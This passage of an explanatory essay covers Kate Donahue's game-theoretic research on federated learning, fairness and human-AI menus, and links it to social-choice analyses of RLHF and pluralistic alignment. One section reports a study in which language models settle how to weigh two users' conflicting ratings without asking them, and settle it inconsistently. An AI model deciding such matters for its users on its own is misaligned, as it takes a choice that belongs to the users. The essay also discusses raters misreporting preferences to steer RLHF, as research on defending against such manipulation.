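# Kate Donahue's research on aggregation and incentives, and what it means for pluralistic alignment

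## Who is Kate Donahue, and why is combining preferences a problem for AI alignment?

Kate Donahue is a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. She uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what other people decide, to study how people share, use and choose AI systems. She completed her doctorate at Cornell under Jon Kleinberg in 2024 and was then a postdoctoral researcher at MIT with Manish Raghavan. Her assistant professorship at Illinois began in summer 2026, according to AImpact's *Kate Donahue*, a profile from a research centre at the university. She has studied federated learning, in which parties train a shared model without pooling their raw data, and when some of them would do better to break away. She described her approach in a talk abstract in Georgia Tech's *Upcoming Events* (2024): "we view agents with data as game-theoretic players".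 She has also studied people who make decisions with an algorithm's help and, most recently, developers who compete for the same users.

Donahue's stated positions on alignment are in her papers. She comes closest to a general remark on AI risk in the abstract of an April 2024 talk, where she wrote that AI "can be a boon to society, or can also have negative impacts" (Illinois Computer Science, *Special Seminar*, 2024). *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025), which she co-wrote, uses "misaligned" to mean that an algorithm and a person have different true rankings of the options, without implying that the algorithm has hostile or hidden goals.

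If a system has one ranking and its users disagree, it must be misaligned with some of them in that sense. Pluralistic alignment aims to design AI systems that serve people with different values and preferences, instead of one averaged person. The usual way of training language models on human feedback fits them to an averaged person. To find out what preferences that averaged person has, researchers have turned to social choice theory, the study of rules that turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. Their results are not Donahue's, and connecting her work to them is mostly a matter of interpretation.

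### How training makes one score out of many people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with a language model that can already answer prompts. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. Developers use many of these picks to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

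The fitting step normally relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A chosen over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Developers choose the scores that make the recorded picks as probable as possible. The formula doesn't include who made each pick, which is reasonable if annotators are all noisy observers of one truth. But when annotators really disagree, fitting the scores has to settle the disagreement somehow, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. The fit then aggregates the annotators' preferences by a rule that developers seldom choose on purpose.

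Suppose 60% of people value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.9, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons. The reward model that best fits these comparisons scores A higher than B by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Yet the average value is 0.60 for A and 0.94 for B. The ranking differs from the averages because each person's pick counts the same, even though the majority gains only 0.1 from A and the minority loses 1.

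Training can then enlarge the error. In the idealised optimum, an answer's final probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(strength × score), where strength is a training setting. If A and B start out equally likely and the strength is 10, the trained model gives A about 98% of the time.

The outcome can improve when people choose less consistently, because their inconsistency reflects how much they care, which perfectly consistent votes don't show. Suppose each person chooses by their own Bradley–Terry formula, with their values multiplied by a number β, where a higher β makes their choices more consistent. At β = 5, the majority, who barely care, pick A only 62% of the time, while the minority almost never do. A then wins about 38% of comparisons overall, and B correctly ranks first. A regains the lead only when β exceeds about 16.

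### What social choice theory has found

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that Bradley–Terry fitting, given unlimited data and a free choice of score for every answer, follows a voting rule called Borda count. It ranks answers by their average probability of beating the others. This is because each answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual win rate at the best fit, and a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate. Halpern and colleagues trace this equality to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on ranking tournament players.

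Borda count favours broadly acceptable compromises over divisive answers, which can be a virtue, but it underweights strong feelings. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. This saves the majority a little time but deprives poorer students of information they badly need. The researchers do not treat giving more weight to strong feelings as an obvious cure, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also proved that no method can always recover average values from comparisons of this kind, however many it gets. And because Borda is open to strategic voting, annotators may have a reason to misreport their preferences.

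Their experiment used a public dataset in which annotators judged half the pairs of answers on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A model trained on the helpfulness half gave the harmful answer the higher score 52.4% of the time, one trained on the harmlessness half 3.7%, and one trained on both 25.1%. Siththaranjan and colleagues then learned a spread of scores for each answer and judged it by the low end, which cut the 25.1% rate to 13.4% but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. The conflict was between two sets of instructions rather than two groups of people, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the mechanism than for any claim about clashing values.

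Borda count at least respects unanimity, meaning that if everyone prefers one answer to another, it ranks that answer higher. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that reward models can violate even this condition. Real reward models compute scores from features of the answers, using the same parameters for all of them, so they can't set each answer's score independently. The paper studies the case where the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. For Bradley–Terry and a wide family of similar fitting methods, it constructs populations in which everyone prefers one answer to another but the fitted model ranks it lower, because the parameters that best fit the bulk of the comparisons get the unanimous one wrong. The same methods can also fail to return a ranking that a majority supports on every pair.

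Ge and colleagues designed a rule that satisfies both requirements, and Halpern and colleagues report that later work extends the unanimity failure to richer reward models. The proofs show that this failure can happen but not how often it does, and perfect unanimity is rare anyway. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) offers a more practical algorithm, which breaks the two requirements less often than the linear Bradley–Terry model on synthetic and real preference data but isn't guaranteed to always satisfy them.

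Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much value the people a model serves can lose in this way. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to the average value a method delivers. In the example with clean votes, the ratio is 0.94/0.60, or about 1.6. Their model assumes that people choose noisily, with sharpness β, and that values lie between 0 and 1. For large β and unlimited comparisons, the bounds on distortion are as follows.

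| Method | No limit on drift from the starting model | Drift limited |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Between about β and the order of β² | At least exponential in β; no bound at all for some ways of choosing pairs |
| Nash learning from human feedback | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Any method, with one comparison per person | At least about β/2 | At least about β/2 |

The exact value of "about β/2" is (β/2)(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β), and the upper bound for RLHF without a drift limit is the square of that. At β = 5, these are roughly 2.5 and 6.4. Some loss is unavoidable because a small group that cares a lot and a large group that cares a little can produce the same win rates.

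The exponential result depends on a particular set-up with three answers. Almost everyone loves answer c and slightly prefers a to b, while a tiny minority wants b. Most comparisons set a or b against c, and the minority's votes are just enough to lift b's score above a's. This would be harmless if the language model could move to c, but the starting model almost never produces c and the limit on drift keeps it that way, so training favors b over a. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the starting model generates the compared answers, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to apply the bound to a real system.

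Nash learning avoids this problem because it doesn't use a single score. It trains for a mix of answers that wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against any other mix the model may produce. In the one-comparison setting, no method has a better worst case. The bounds for RLHF without a drift limit also apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting the same formula to users' votes. Its top model could therefore, in principle, serve the average user much worse than a lower-ranked one.

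By June 2026, when Halpern and colleagues published their survey, researchers had found other weak points. A Borda count averages over rival answers, so ten paraphrases of one rival count ten times, and language models produce many paraphrases. Weighting each answer by how distinctive it is fixes this, but someone has to decide what counts as similar. The survey also reports that, under some structural assumptions, collecting two comparisons from each annotator instead of one is enough to identify the types of people in the population and how common each type is. Developers could then optimise for any social goal they chose.

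### Which rule, and who picks it

They would still have to pick the goal. Maximising the average, which economists call utilitarian welfare, selects B in the example. This lets one person's gain make up for another's loss, and assumes that the two can be measured on a common scale. A rule that protects the worst-off also selects B, since the least satisfied person gets 0.9 under B and nothing under A. If the majority valued B at only 0.3, maximising the average would select A, by 0.60 to 0.58, but the worst-off rule would still select B, however large the majority. Adopting that rule means accepting that no amount of benefit to the better-off can justify leaving the worst-off person with less.

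If developers train several models, the 60% can get A and the 40% can get B, so everyone gets an answer they value at 1. But someone must decide which differences between people warrant separate models, and developers usually do this by grouping annotators by demographics or by patterns in their choices. Letting each user choose, or adapting the model to each user, puts that person's present wishes first. Halpern and colleagues note the worry that this narrows what people see and hardens their existing views. Neither separate models nor personalization helps when a group needs one answer.

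People who favour pluralism have different goals for it. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) distinguish three: covering the range of views people hold, following a perspective the user specifies, and matching how common each view is in a population. They insist that developers also say whose preferences define success. In their example, two groups of equal size choose an option 80% and 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two groups' rates matches the overall rate of 50% but is wrong about both groups. Of the 70 works they reviewed, only 29 specified both a goal and an observed population to check it against.

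Language models already make this choice on users' behalf. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus 2,000 problems in which two people had rated five options and wanted a joint recommendation. In 1,200 of them, the option with the highest total rating differed from the one with the highest minimum rating. In one, the two people rated option C 1 and 9 and option D 4 and 4, so C had the highest total and D had the highest minimum.

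When the prompt did not mention who should decide how to weigh the ratings, the models recommended a single option in 93% to 98% of these conflicts. When the prompt said that users kept that decision for themselves, GPT did so once and the other models never did. Instead, the models set out the alternatives and asked the users. They still recommended an option in 83% to 100% of cases where both people had the same favourite, so they were not simply being cautious about everything.

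When told to choose a method themselves, the models always made a choice, but their choices differed. On the synthetic ratings, GPT and Qwen picked the highest-total option about 80% of the time and Claude 53%. On real film ratings, GPT picked it 58% of the time, Qwen 86% and Claude 41%. For options C and D above, GPT and Qwen recommended C and Claude recommended D. All three applied either rule without error when Du named it, so bad arithmetic does not explain the variation. The models also do not seem to follow a settled policy, since repeating an identical prompt changed the choice in 8% to 20% of cases. Two people with numerical ratings are very different from a population of annotators, but it is still informative that the model picks the rule, usually without asking, unless users specify one.

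### Are preferences the right thing to combine?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think preferences are the wrong starting point, whatever rule is used to combine them. People construct preferences from values and reasons, revise them, and sometimes adapt them to bad circumstances, so satisfying a person's preferences doesn't always benefit them. Annotators in RLHF mostly judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, rather than report what they want for themselves. If most of them fail to notice some form of discrimination, a model trained on their majority view will cause harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people it affects negotiate those standards. On copyright, for instance, rights holders might be able to veto something most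 users would enjoy.

The best reply to this objection is in a footnote by Halpern and colleagues, though they were making a general point rather than responding to it. They observe that a written constitution for an AI system is itself the product of aggregated preferences over principles, and that someone must still use discretion when the principles conflict. This seems right about procedure, since people who negotiate a standard will disagree about it, and a veto for rights holders is an aggregation rule like any other. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about what people are voting on. Annotators may well vote differently when asked what a fair assistant would do than when asked which answer they like, and no voting rule can make up for asking the wrong question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still want to use preferences as information about what people care about. Donahue's models take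 people's true rankings as given, so the objection applies to them too, though this is an inference that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not make.

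## When do people with different data stay in a shared model, and who gains from it?

In federated learning, each party fits a model to its own data and sends only the fitted parameters to a coordinator, who averages them, usually giving more weight to parties with more data. Phone keyboards can learn to predict the next word this way, and the method would suit hospitals that can't exchange patient records. The averaged model draws on more data than any one party has, but it describes a mixture of populations that one hospital's patients may not resemble. In *Model-sharing Games*, Donahue and Kleinberg (2020) worked out when a party would do better to leave.

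### Less noise, more bias

In the simplest version of their model, each member j wants to estimate its own true average, such as the effect of a procedure on its own patients. It has n_j samples. The samples are noisy, with average variance μ_e, and the members' true averages differ from each other with variance σ². Members know how much data they have but not whether their own truth is unusual. If N is the total number of samples, member j's expected squared error in the shared model is

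err_j = μ_e/N + σ² [Σ_{i≠j} n_i² + (N − n_j)²] / N².

The first term is random error, which shrinks as the group gathers more data. The second is bias, the expected squared distance between the group's blend of truths and member j's own truth. Bias grows with the share of the data from other members. A member working alone has no bias, so its error is μ_e/n_j.

If M members have n samples each, the formula reduces to (1/M)(μ_e/n) + (1 − 1/M)σ². This is a weighted average of σ² and the error from working alone, μ_e/n, and every extra member moves it closer to σ². So pooling helps everyone when n is below μ_e/σ² and hurts everyone when n is above it.

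Donahue and Kleinberg illustrate this with three hospitals, setting μ_e = 10 and σ² = 1, which puts the threshold at 10 samples. If each hospital has 5 samples, its error is 2 alone, 1.5 in a pair and 1.3 with all three. If each has 25, its error is 0.4 alone, 0.7 in a pair and 0.8 with all three. The interesting case is when two hospitals have 5 samples each and the third has 25.

| Arrangement | Small hospitals' errors | Large hospital's error |
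|---|---|---|
| All separate | 2 and 2 | 0.40 |
| Small hospitals together, large one alone | 1.50 and 1.50 | 0.40 |
| One small hospital with the large one | 1.72 in the pair, 2 alone | 0.39 |
| All three together | 1.55 and 1.55 | 0.41 |

The large hospital would most like to pair with one small hospital, which would add a little data without shifting the model much. But the large hospital would supply 25 of that pair's 30 samples, so the model would mostly fit the large hospital's patients, and the small hospital would do better with the other small one. The small hospitals also prefer their pair to a group of three, which the large hospital would leave anyway. An arrangement is core-stable if no set of members would all gain by leaving to form a new group. The only core-stable arrangement here is therefore the two small hospitals together and the large one alone. The large hospital does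 almost as well alone as it would with a small partner.

Donahue and Kleinberg prove that when each member has one of two amounts of data, some arrangement is always individually stable, meaning no single member wants to move to another group that would accept it. The arrangement they construct isn't always core-stable, so some set of members may all prefer to leave and form their own group. These results are purely theoretical, and cover estimating averages and linear regression with many more samples than variables. Language models are very different from these settings, although the conflict between noise and bias is much more general.

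### Letting members adjust the model

In coarse-grained federation, each member blends the shared model with its own, using a single weight it chooses. With the best weight, every member does better than it would alone, so nobody leaves by itself, but a group might leave together. Suppose three members have 30 samples each and a fourth has 300. All are above the threshold of 10, so with one unadjusted model they would all work alone. With coarse-grained weights, each small member's error is 0.333 alone, 0.280 with everyone, and 0.278 with just the other two small members. The three leave together because the fourth member supplies 77% of the shared model's data, and they can't reduce its influence without also reducing each other's.

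Fine-grained federation removes this problem by letting each member set a separate weight on every other member's model. The small members' error falls to 0.269 when everyone takes part, and the large member's falls from 0.0333 alone to 0.0325. Keeping everyone together is now the only core-stable arrangement, whatever the members' sizes, because a member can always give an unhelpful partner a weight of zero. However, the members no longer share a single model. The best weights also depend on μ_e and σ², which someone has to estimate.

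### How good and how fair are stable groups?

Stable groups may still be bad for the population as a whole. *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2021) returns to the single unadjusted model and measures total error, weighting each member by its number of samples. Putting everyone in one group can be arbitrarily worse than the best arrangement, and so can leaving everyone alone. The best arrangement is easy to find by adding members to a group in order from fewest samples to most, and stopping when the next member would do better alone.

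Members acting in their own interest can move away from the arrangement with the lowest total error. When three members have 1, 8 and 15 samples, total error is lowest if the two smallest share a model. But the smallest would rather join the largest, which welcomes it, and total error rises by 0.45%. Donahue and Kleinberg proved that total error in an individually stable arrangement is never more than nine times the lowest possible. The increase in this example is far below that limit, so the limit may be very pessimistic.

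How the members' errors are weighted matters more here than the instability. If the three members counted equally, the best arrangement would be all three together, with an average error of about 1.25 instead of 1.50. Weighting by samples makes the member with 15 samples count fifteen times as much as the member with one. The paper warns that an arrangement that is "optimal" in this technical sense can still be unfair.

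*Fairness in model-sharing games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2023) uses two definitions of fairness that suit different situations. Egalitarian fairness limits how far members' errors can differ, which makes sense if a hospital has little data because it is poor. Proportional fairness rewards members for what they contribute, which makes more sense if the hospital didn't bother to collect data.

For egalitarian fairness, if the largest member has c times μ_e/σ² samples, no member's error can exceed 2c + 1 times another's. In the group with 5, 5 and 25 samples, c is 2.5 and the limit is 6, while the actual ratio is about 3.8. The limit holds for both the single model and fine-grained federation, and no tighter one is possible in general. Because it grows with c, the limit is weak when one member has a huge amount of data.

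Proportional fairness requires that a member with a fifth of another's data has at most five times the other's error. Fine-grained federation always satisfies this, but a single model can violate it. For example, when two members have 6 and 40 samples, the larger has 6.67 times as much data, but the smaller has 6.89 times as much error. The larger member's error is then 0.251, compared with 0.250 alone, so it would leave. Donahue and Kleinberg proved that whenever a single model violates proportional fairness, at least one member would do better alone. They point out that this is useful even if members can't opt out, because an organiser who sees a violation knows that the arrangement is making someone worse off.

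The converse doesn't hold, because a shared model can be perfectly fair by both definitions and still leave every member worse off. If three hospitals with 25 samples each share a model, their errors are identical, but each hospital's error is twice what it would be alone.

The first paper is unusually open about its value judgements. Donahue and Kleinberg present it as a description of what members would do, and say that society might prefer wide participation or similar error rates even if predictions were less accurate. They measure error by its square, which treats overestimates and underestimates as equally harmful and large mistakes as disproportionately harmful. They take the ban on sharing raw data as fixed, which ranks it above accuracy, and they assume that the problem calls for better predictions. They also average over the truths a member might have, so a member whose truth is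 far from the others' can do much worse than the formula predicts. This last assumption is the most serious for pluralism, because the average can hide how badly a shared model serves a minority with unusual needs.

### Contributors who choose their effort or their privacy

In the model-sharing papers, members choose only whom to join. *Private Blotto* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2023) studies people who choose where to contribute. Its main example is Community Notes, the system on X in which users add context to misleading posts and vote on each other's notes. The paper is named after Colonel Blotto, a 1921 game in which two commanders divide their troops between battlefields. In Donahue and Kleinberg's version, people belong to one of two opposed camps, and each person decides for themselves which one item to label. Everyone cares about the result on every item.

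A median rule decides each item in favor of whichever camp has more people labeling it. A mean rule sets the result in proportion to the two camps' numbers. Suppose 50 people from camp A and 48 from camp B label one post, while two more from camp B label another. Under the median rule, nobody has a reason to move, because one person can't change either result. Under the mean rule, a member of camp A would move to the second post, because one person has far more influence among three people than among 98.

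This contrast holds generally when there are at least as many people as items and the penalty for leaving an item empty is high enough. Under the median rule, a stable arrangement almost always exists (with three items, the only exceptions are camps of four and one or of five and one), but stable arrangements can waste a great deal of effort. Under the mean rule, every stable arrangement spreads each camp almost evenly, to within one person per item, but there may be no stable arrangement, even for very large camps. One would always exist if people could split their effort between items. When items outnumber people, the choice of rule hardly matters, and a platform does better to make neglected posts more prominent. The real Community Notes rule is more sophisticated than either, so these results are better read as advice about smooth and sharp rules than as predictions about X.

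Contributors can also decide how much to reveal. In *Data Sharing with Endogenous Choices over Differential Privacy Levels*, Bassily, Donahue and colleagues (2026) studied people who add random noise to their data before pooling it. More noise protects the person who adds it but makes the shared estimate worse for everyone. In an example with three identical people, the estimate has a variance of about 1.5 when each chooses the noise selfishly and about 0.9 when a planner minimises their total costs. A single unshared data point would have a variance of 1, so pooling with selfishly chosen noise gives a worse estimate than not pooling. The example assumes that all three take part, but once privacy costs are included, they would all rather stay out, even with the noise levels the planner chooses.

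The results for large groups are more encouraging. Bassily and colleagues compared free choice with a compromise in which a central designer sets one noise level and people decide only whether to join. Under the standard assumption that a person's privacy cost depends on their own noise and not on the size of the group, adding people under free choice never improves accuracy by more than a constant factor. Under the compromise, variance falls with the cube root of the number of people, so having a thousand times as many people cuts it roughly tenfold. The compromise came within a constant factor of full central control for all the privacy costs they considered. In this model, then, nearly all the loss comes from letting people choose their own noise, and little comes from letting them choose whether to join.

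### Raters who misreport

Donahue's contributors may withhold effort or accuracy, but they don't lie about what they want, as people who rate answers for RLHF might. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models raters who lie in this way to pull the trained model towards their own tastes. It shows that one such rater can make the result of an existing method almost as bad as possible. In the paper's construction, the rater disagrees with all the others and wins by pretending to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody.

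A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. With k raters, any strategyproof method can deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable average benefit. The proof uses a classic theorem of voting theory that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options, and both kinds of rule can ignore what almost everyone wants.

To limit the effect of exaggeration, Kleine Buening and colleagues fit separate preferences for each rater and take the median on each feature, with an allowance for uncertainty. Exaggeration shifts a median much less than a mean. Their method is approximately strategyproof and approaches the best result as the number of raters and comparisons grows, provided that the trained model can adjust each feature independently. That is a strong condition, since a more cautious answer is often less helpful.

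*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows, however, that raters who always pick the answer they prefer can lie about which answer that is but not about how strongly they feel. As raters approach this consistency, RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule that decides each issue by a separate vote. The two are close whenever every rater has a clear preference on every question the deployed model will face. This is awkward for anyone who wants training to respect strong feelings, because the inconsistent choices that reveal those feelings also let raters exaggerate them.

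Other defences are at an earlier stage. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists rules that are harder to manipulate than Borda-like averaging, explicit models of how raters differ, and richer forms of feedback. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) notes that existing systems for adjusting raters' weights over time largely assume honesty, and looks for one that doesn't. These arguments are mostly about what raters could do, but a paid rater who will never use the finished model has much less reason to manipulate it than a campaigner does.

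### Is a reward model like a shared hospital model?

The model-sharing papers do not discuss reward models, so the comparison is an interpretation, though a partly justified one. Like a single hospital model, a single reward model combines data from sources that differ, and whoever supplies more data has more influence. Adding raters reduces noise but does not remove the bias against people whose views are far from the combined view. If a group has enough data of its own, a separate model may serve it better.

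Raters' incentives are quite different from hospitals', however. A hospital uses the model it helps to build, and if it leaves, it still has its own model. Raters usually can't leave with a model of their own, and nobody promises them that the shared one will suit them. Core stability therefore predicts little about what raters will do. Developers could still use it as a test by asking whether any group would get a better model from its own judgements alone.

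Two further differences make even this test harder to run. Hospitals use the shared model directly, whereas a reward model is used to train another model, and Halpern and colleagues warn that the trained model may not keep the reward model's good aggregation properties. Every hospital also has a true average to estimate, whereas *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers often express no genuine preference. If so, collecting more answers would not reduce the error as the formula assumes.

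Work on training preference models by federated learning is closer to Donahue and Kleinberg's setting. In *PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025), groups jointly trained a model to predict their preferences without pooling their raw answers. The model learned 46% faster than a centrally trained one and scored 4% higher on alignment, with nearly the same fairness between groups. Their follow-up, *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), treated countries as the groups and compared ways of combining their scores into one training signal.

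*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) develops this into a method that favours groups the model has served badly so far. The central model answers survey questions, each group scores the answers locally, and the server combines the scores. A group whose running score is 0.1 below another's gets a coefficient about 2.7 times as large. When scores are nearly equal, the server takes a plain average. Compared with always averaging, the method improved the worst-served group's score by up to 28%. In most of the set-ups tested, it also gave better overall scores than training only for the worst-served group.

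These models were small, with at most three billion parameters, and answered multiple-choice questions. Another model predicted each group's opinions in place of the group itself. In Donahue and Kleinberg's terms, APPA is still a single shared model, with weights based on need instead of data. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (2026) is closer to fine-grained federation. It argues that one global model tends to average conflicting preferences, and aims for personalised models instead. It also identifies the problem that each participant has too little data, as the small hospitals did.

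In *APPA*, Srewa and colleagues mainly compare rules for combining groups with one another and with a baseline trained on the most common answers. Donahue and Kleinberg's work suggests comparing each group's result with that of a model trained for that group alone. Without that comparison, we can't tell from a 28% gain for the worst-served group whether that group should want to be in the shared model.

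## Can one AI assistant help users who disagree with it and with each other?

A hospital can judge a shared model by whether the hospital would do better alone, and a person can judge an AI assistant the same way. Donahue's earlier papers on assistants use a stricter test called complementarity, which requires a person and an algorithm together to do better than either does alone. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) describes structuring collaboration to achieve this as the key challenge when AI enters critical decisions. Her later work examines a question closer to pluralistic alignment, which is whether a single assistant can leave every user better off when users want different things.

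### When a pair does better than either member

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, imagine doctors who grade the severity of a disease with an algorithm's help. In one of their examples there are two equally common kinds of patient, with these average errors:

| | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Doctor using the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of patient | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
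| Second kind of patient | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The doctors achieve complementarity because they give the algorithm three quarters of the weight for the first kind of patient and a quarter for the second. If they gave it the same weight for every patient, complementarity would be impossible. It would also be impossible if the algorithm were better for both kinds, since the doctors could then only make its predictions worse.

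The error for the second kind of patient rises from 0.35 to 0.46. Donahue and her co-authors proved that whenever there is complementarity, at least one group does no better than it would with the unaided human. For every group to gain, the algorithm would have to be better than the doctor for every group, and then the algorithm alone would beat the pair. The proof assumes that the pair's error for each kind of patient lies between the doctor's and the algorithm's, so it doesn't cover cases where the two correct each other's mistakes on the same patient.

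A short menu makes that kind of correction possible. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) studies an algorithm that picks a few options from a longer list for a person to choose among. Both rank the options with random errors that follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of options in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a constant factor. The paper proves that if the two are equally accurate and make independent errors, a menu of two gives them a better chance of finding the best option than either has alone. With three options and a factor of about 2.7, each finds the best one 67% of the time alone, and together they find it 69% of the time.

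The benefit disappears if the person is fully anchored, meaning that they treat the algorithm's order as the truth and make random errors around it. The pair then always does worse than the algorithm alone, and in this example its success rate falls to 55%. Partial anchoring does less damage, especially with short menus. Donahue and her co-authors also found that an accurate person can gain from a somewhat less accurate algorithm, but an accurate algorithm gains from a less accurate person only if the difference in accuracy is very small. Complementarity therefore gets harder to achieve as algorithms become more accurate than their users.

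Experiments with generative AI suggest that it is already hard for a person and an AI to do better together than either does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined results from 420 papers and found that people with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular task.

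### How a differing ranking can help

In both of Donahue's earlier models, the person and the algorithm want the same outcome. Song and colleagues kept the menu but let the person's and the algorithm's true rankings differ. They also changed the standard of success, comparing each user's result only with what that user would achieve unaided. When people have different tastes, there is no objectively right choice by which to score the algorithm alone. The algorithm achieves uplift if every type of user does better with it.

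In their opening example, a driver named Alice chooses between three routes. She is a noisy user, meaning she sometimes fails to pick the option she truly prefers. She confuses her best route with her second-best 10% of the time, but never with her third, so on her own she picks the best route 90% of the time. A menu of her top two doesn't help, because those are the two she confuses. With a menu of her best and worst routes, she always picks the best.

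The same menu could help someone who disagrees with Alice completely. Suppose Bob's ranking is the reverse of hers, and he also confuses his best route with the middle one 10% of the time. With a menu of the two outer routes, both of them pick their favourite every time. Their disagreement does no harm here because each can easily reject the other's favourite.

Song and colleagues' first theorem compares two algorithms whose rankings are identical except that one swaps two options, putting the one the user likes less above the one they like more. The swap helps the user if both options are among those they value least, and hurts them if one of the two is their favourite. Moving an option down makes it appear on fewer menus, so the user is more likely to end up with each of the others, which are mostly better if the demoted option is one they value little, but all worse if it is their favourite.

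The second theorem covers users who value only their favourite option. The most helpful algorithm ranks that favourite first and the other options in the reverse of the user's order. The least helpful one keeps the user's order but moves the favourite to the bottom. In the earlier example with three options and menus of two, users' chances of finding their favourite are as follows:

| Who narrows the options | Chance of finding the best |
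|---|---|
| Nobody; the user chooses from all three | 67% |
| An algorithm with the user's own ranking | 69% |
| An algorithm that ranks the best first and the second-best last | 74% |
| An algorithm that ranks the second-best first and the best last | 25% |

The most and least helpful algorithms both disagree with the user, but the most helpful one must still agree about the favourite, so the theorem doesn't show that disagreement in general is useful. An algorithm that knew the favourite for certain could recommend it without a menu. The menu is useful because the algorithm makes mistakes too, or because it has to serve several people with different favourites.

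The result also weakens when the second-best option has some value. If the third option is worthless, ranking the second-best last helps in this example only if the second-best is worth less than about 42% of the best. More generally, Song and colleagues found that swapping two options hurts when both are nearly as good as the favourite, or when users are so noisy that they are barely more likely to reject a bad option than a good one. Swapping helps when another option is much more valuable than both, the user is reasonably accurate, and the user ranks the two far apart.

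### One menu for a whole population

A designer serving many users could aim for the highest average benefit, or utilitarian welfare. Suppose 99% of users share one ranking and 1% have completely different preferences. Maximising the average means fitting the menu to the majority, even if the minority would do better with no assistant.

Randomness can't raise the highest possible average, because a random menu only achieves the average of the possible menus' results, and always showing the best menu does at least as well. But a fixed menu may never contain the minority's favourite, and Song and colleagues proved that a noisier algorithm can sometimes achieve uplift when a more accurate one fails. They expect a little noise to help a lot, because when an unusual option appears, the people who want it will usually take it, while most others will ignore it.

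The amount of noise needed depends on how well the minority would do alone. Suppose they value only their favourite and would find it in a long catalogue 5% of the time. If it appears on one menu in ten and they recognise it nine times out of ten, their chance of finding it rises to 9%. But if they could find it 90% of the time alone, as Alice does, it would have to appear on more than nine menus in ten, which would take much more than a little noise. Randomness is therefore most promising for minorities who would struggle without help.

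Song and colleagues proved that finding the ranking with the highest average welfare is NP-hard, and so is deciding whether any algorithm of this kind can achieve uplift. No known method solves every large case of either problem quickly. Real cases may be easier, though. The team's optimisation program found the welfare-maximising ranking for 20 options and 720 types of user in under three minutes. When people value only their favourites and at least one option is nobody's favourite, showing every favourite and nothing else gives everyone uplift, provided the menu is long enough. If it isn't, uplift may be impossible.

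Requiring uplift usually lowers the average. In simulations with six options, where users disagreed only about the top three, the largest drop was from 0.989 to 0.954, or about 3.5%. It occurred when most users had similar preferences, which is when a minority is easiest to overlook. That seems a small loss for ensuring that the assistant makes nobody worse off, but the figure comes from one set of invented values and is weak evidence of how large the loss would be in a real product.

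For a more realistic test, the researchers used about 5,000 people's rankings of sushi. They kept five kinds and looked for the best fixed menu of three, giving each person's favourite a value of 4 and their least favourite 0. They compared three menus: the one with the highest average value, the top three kinds from the most common ranking, and the one that helped the most people.

As the simulated diners became more accurate, each menu eventually helped a smaller share of them. This makes sense because a diner who never makes mistakes can't gain from a shorter menu but can lose a favourite. The menu with the highest average value helped substantially fewer people than the other two at most levels of accuracy. The menu from the most common ranking did fairly well on both average value and the share of diners helped. That is encouraging for designers who can't solve the full problem, though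 the result comes from only one dataset with ten possible menus.

### Are inconsistent choices mistakes?

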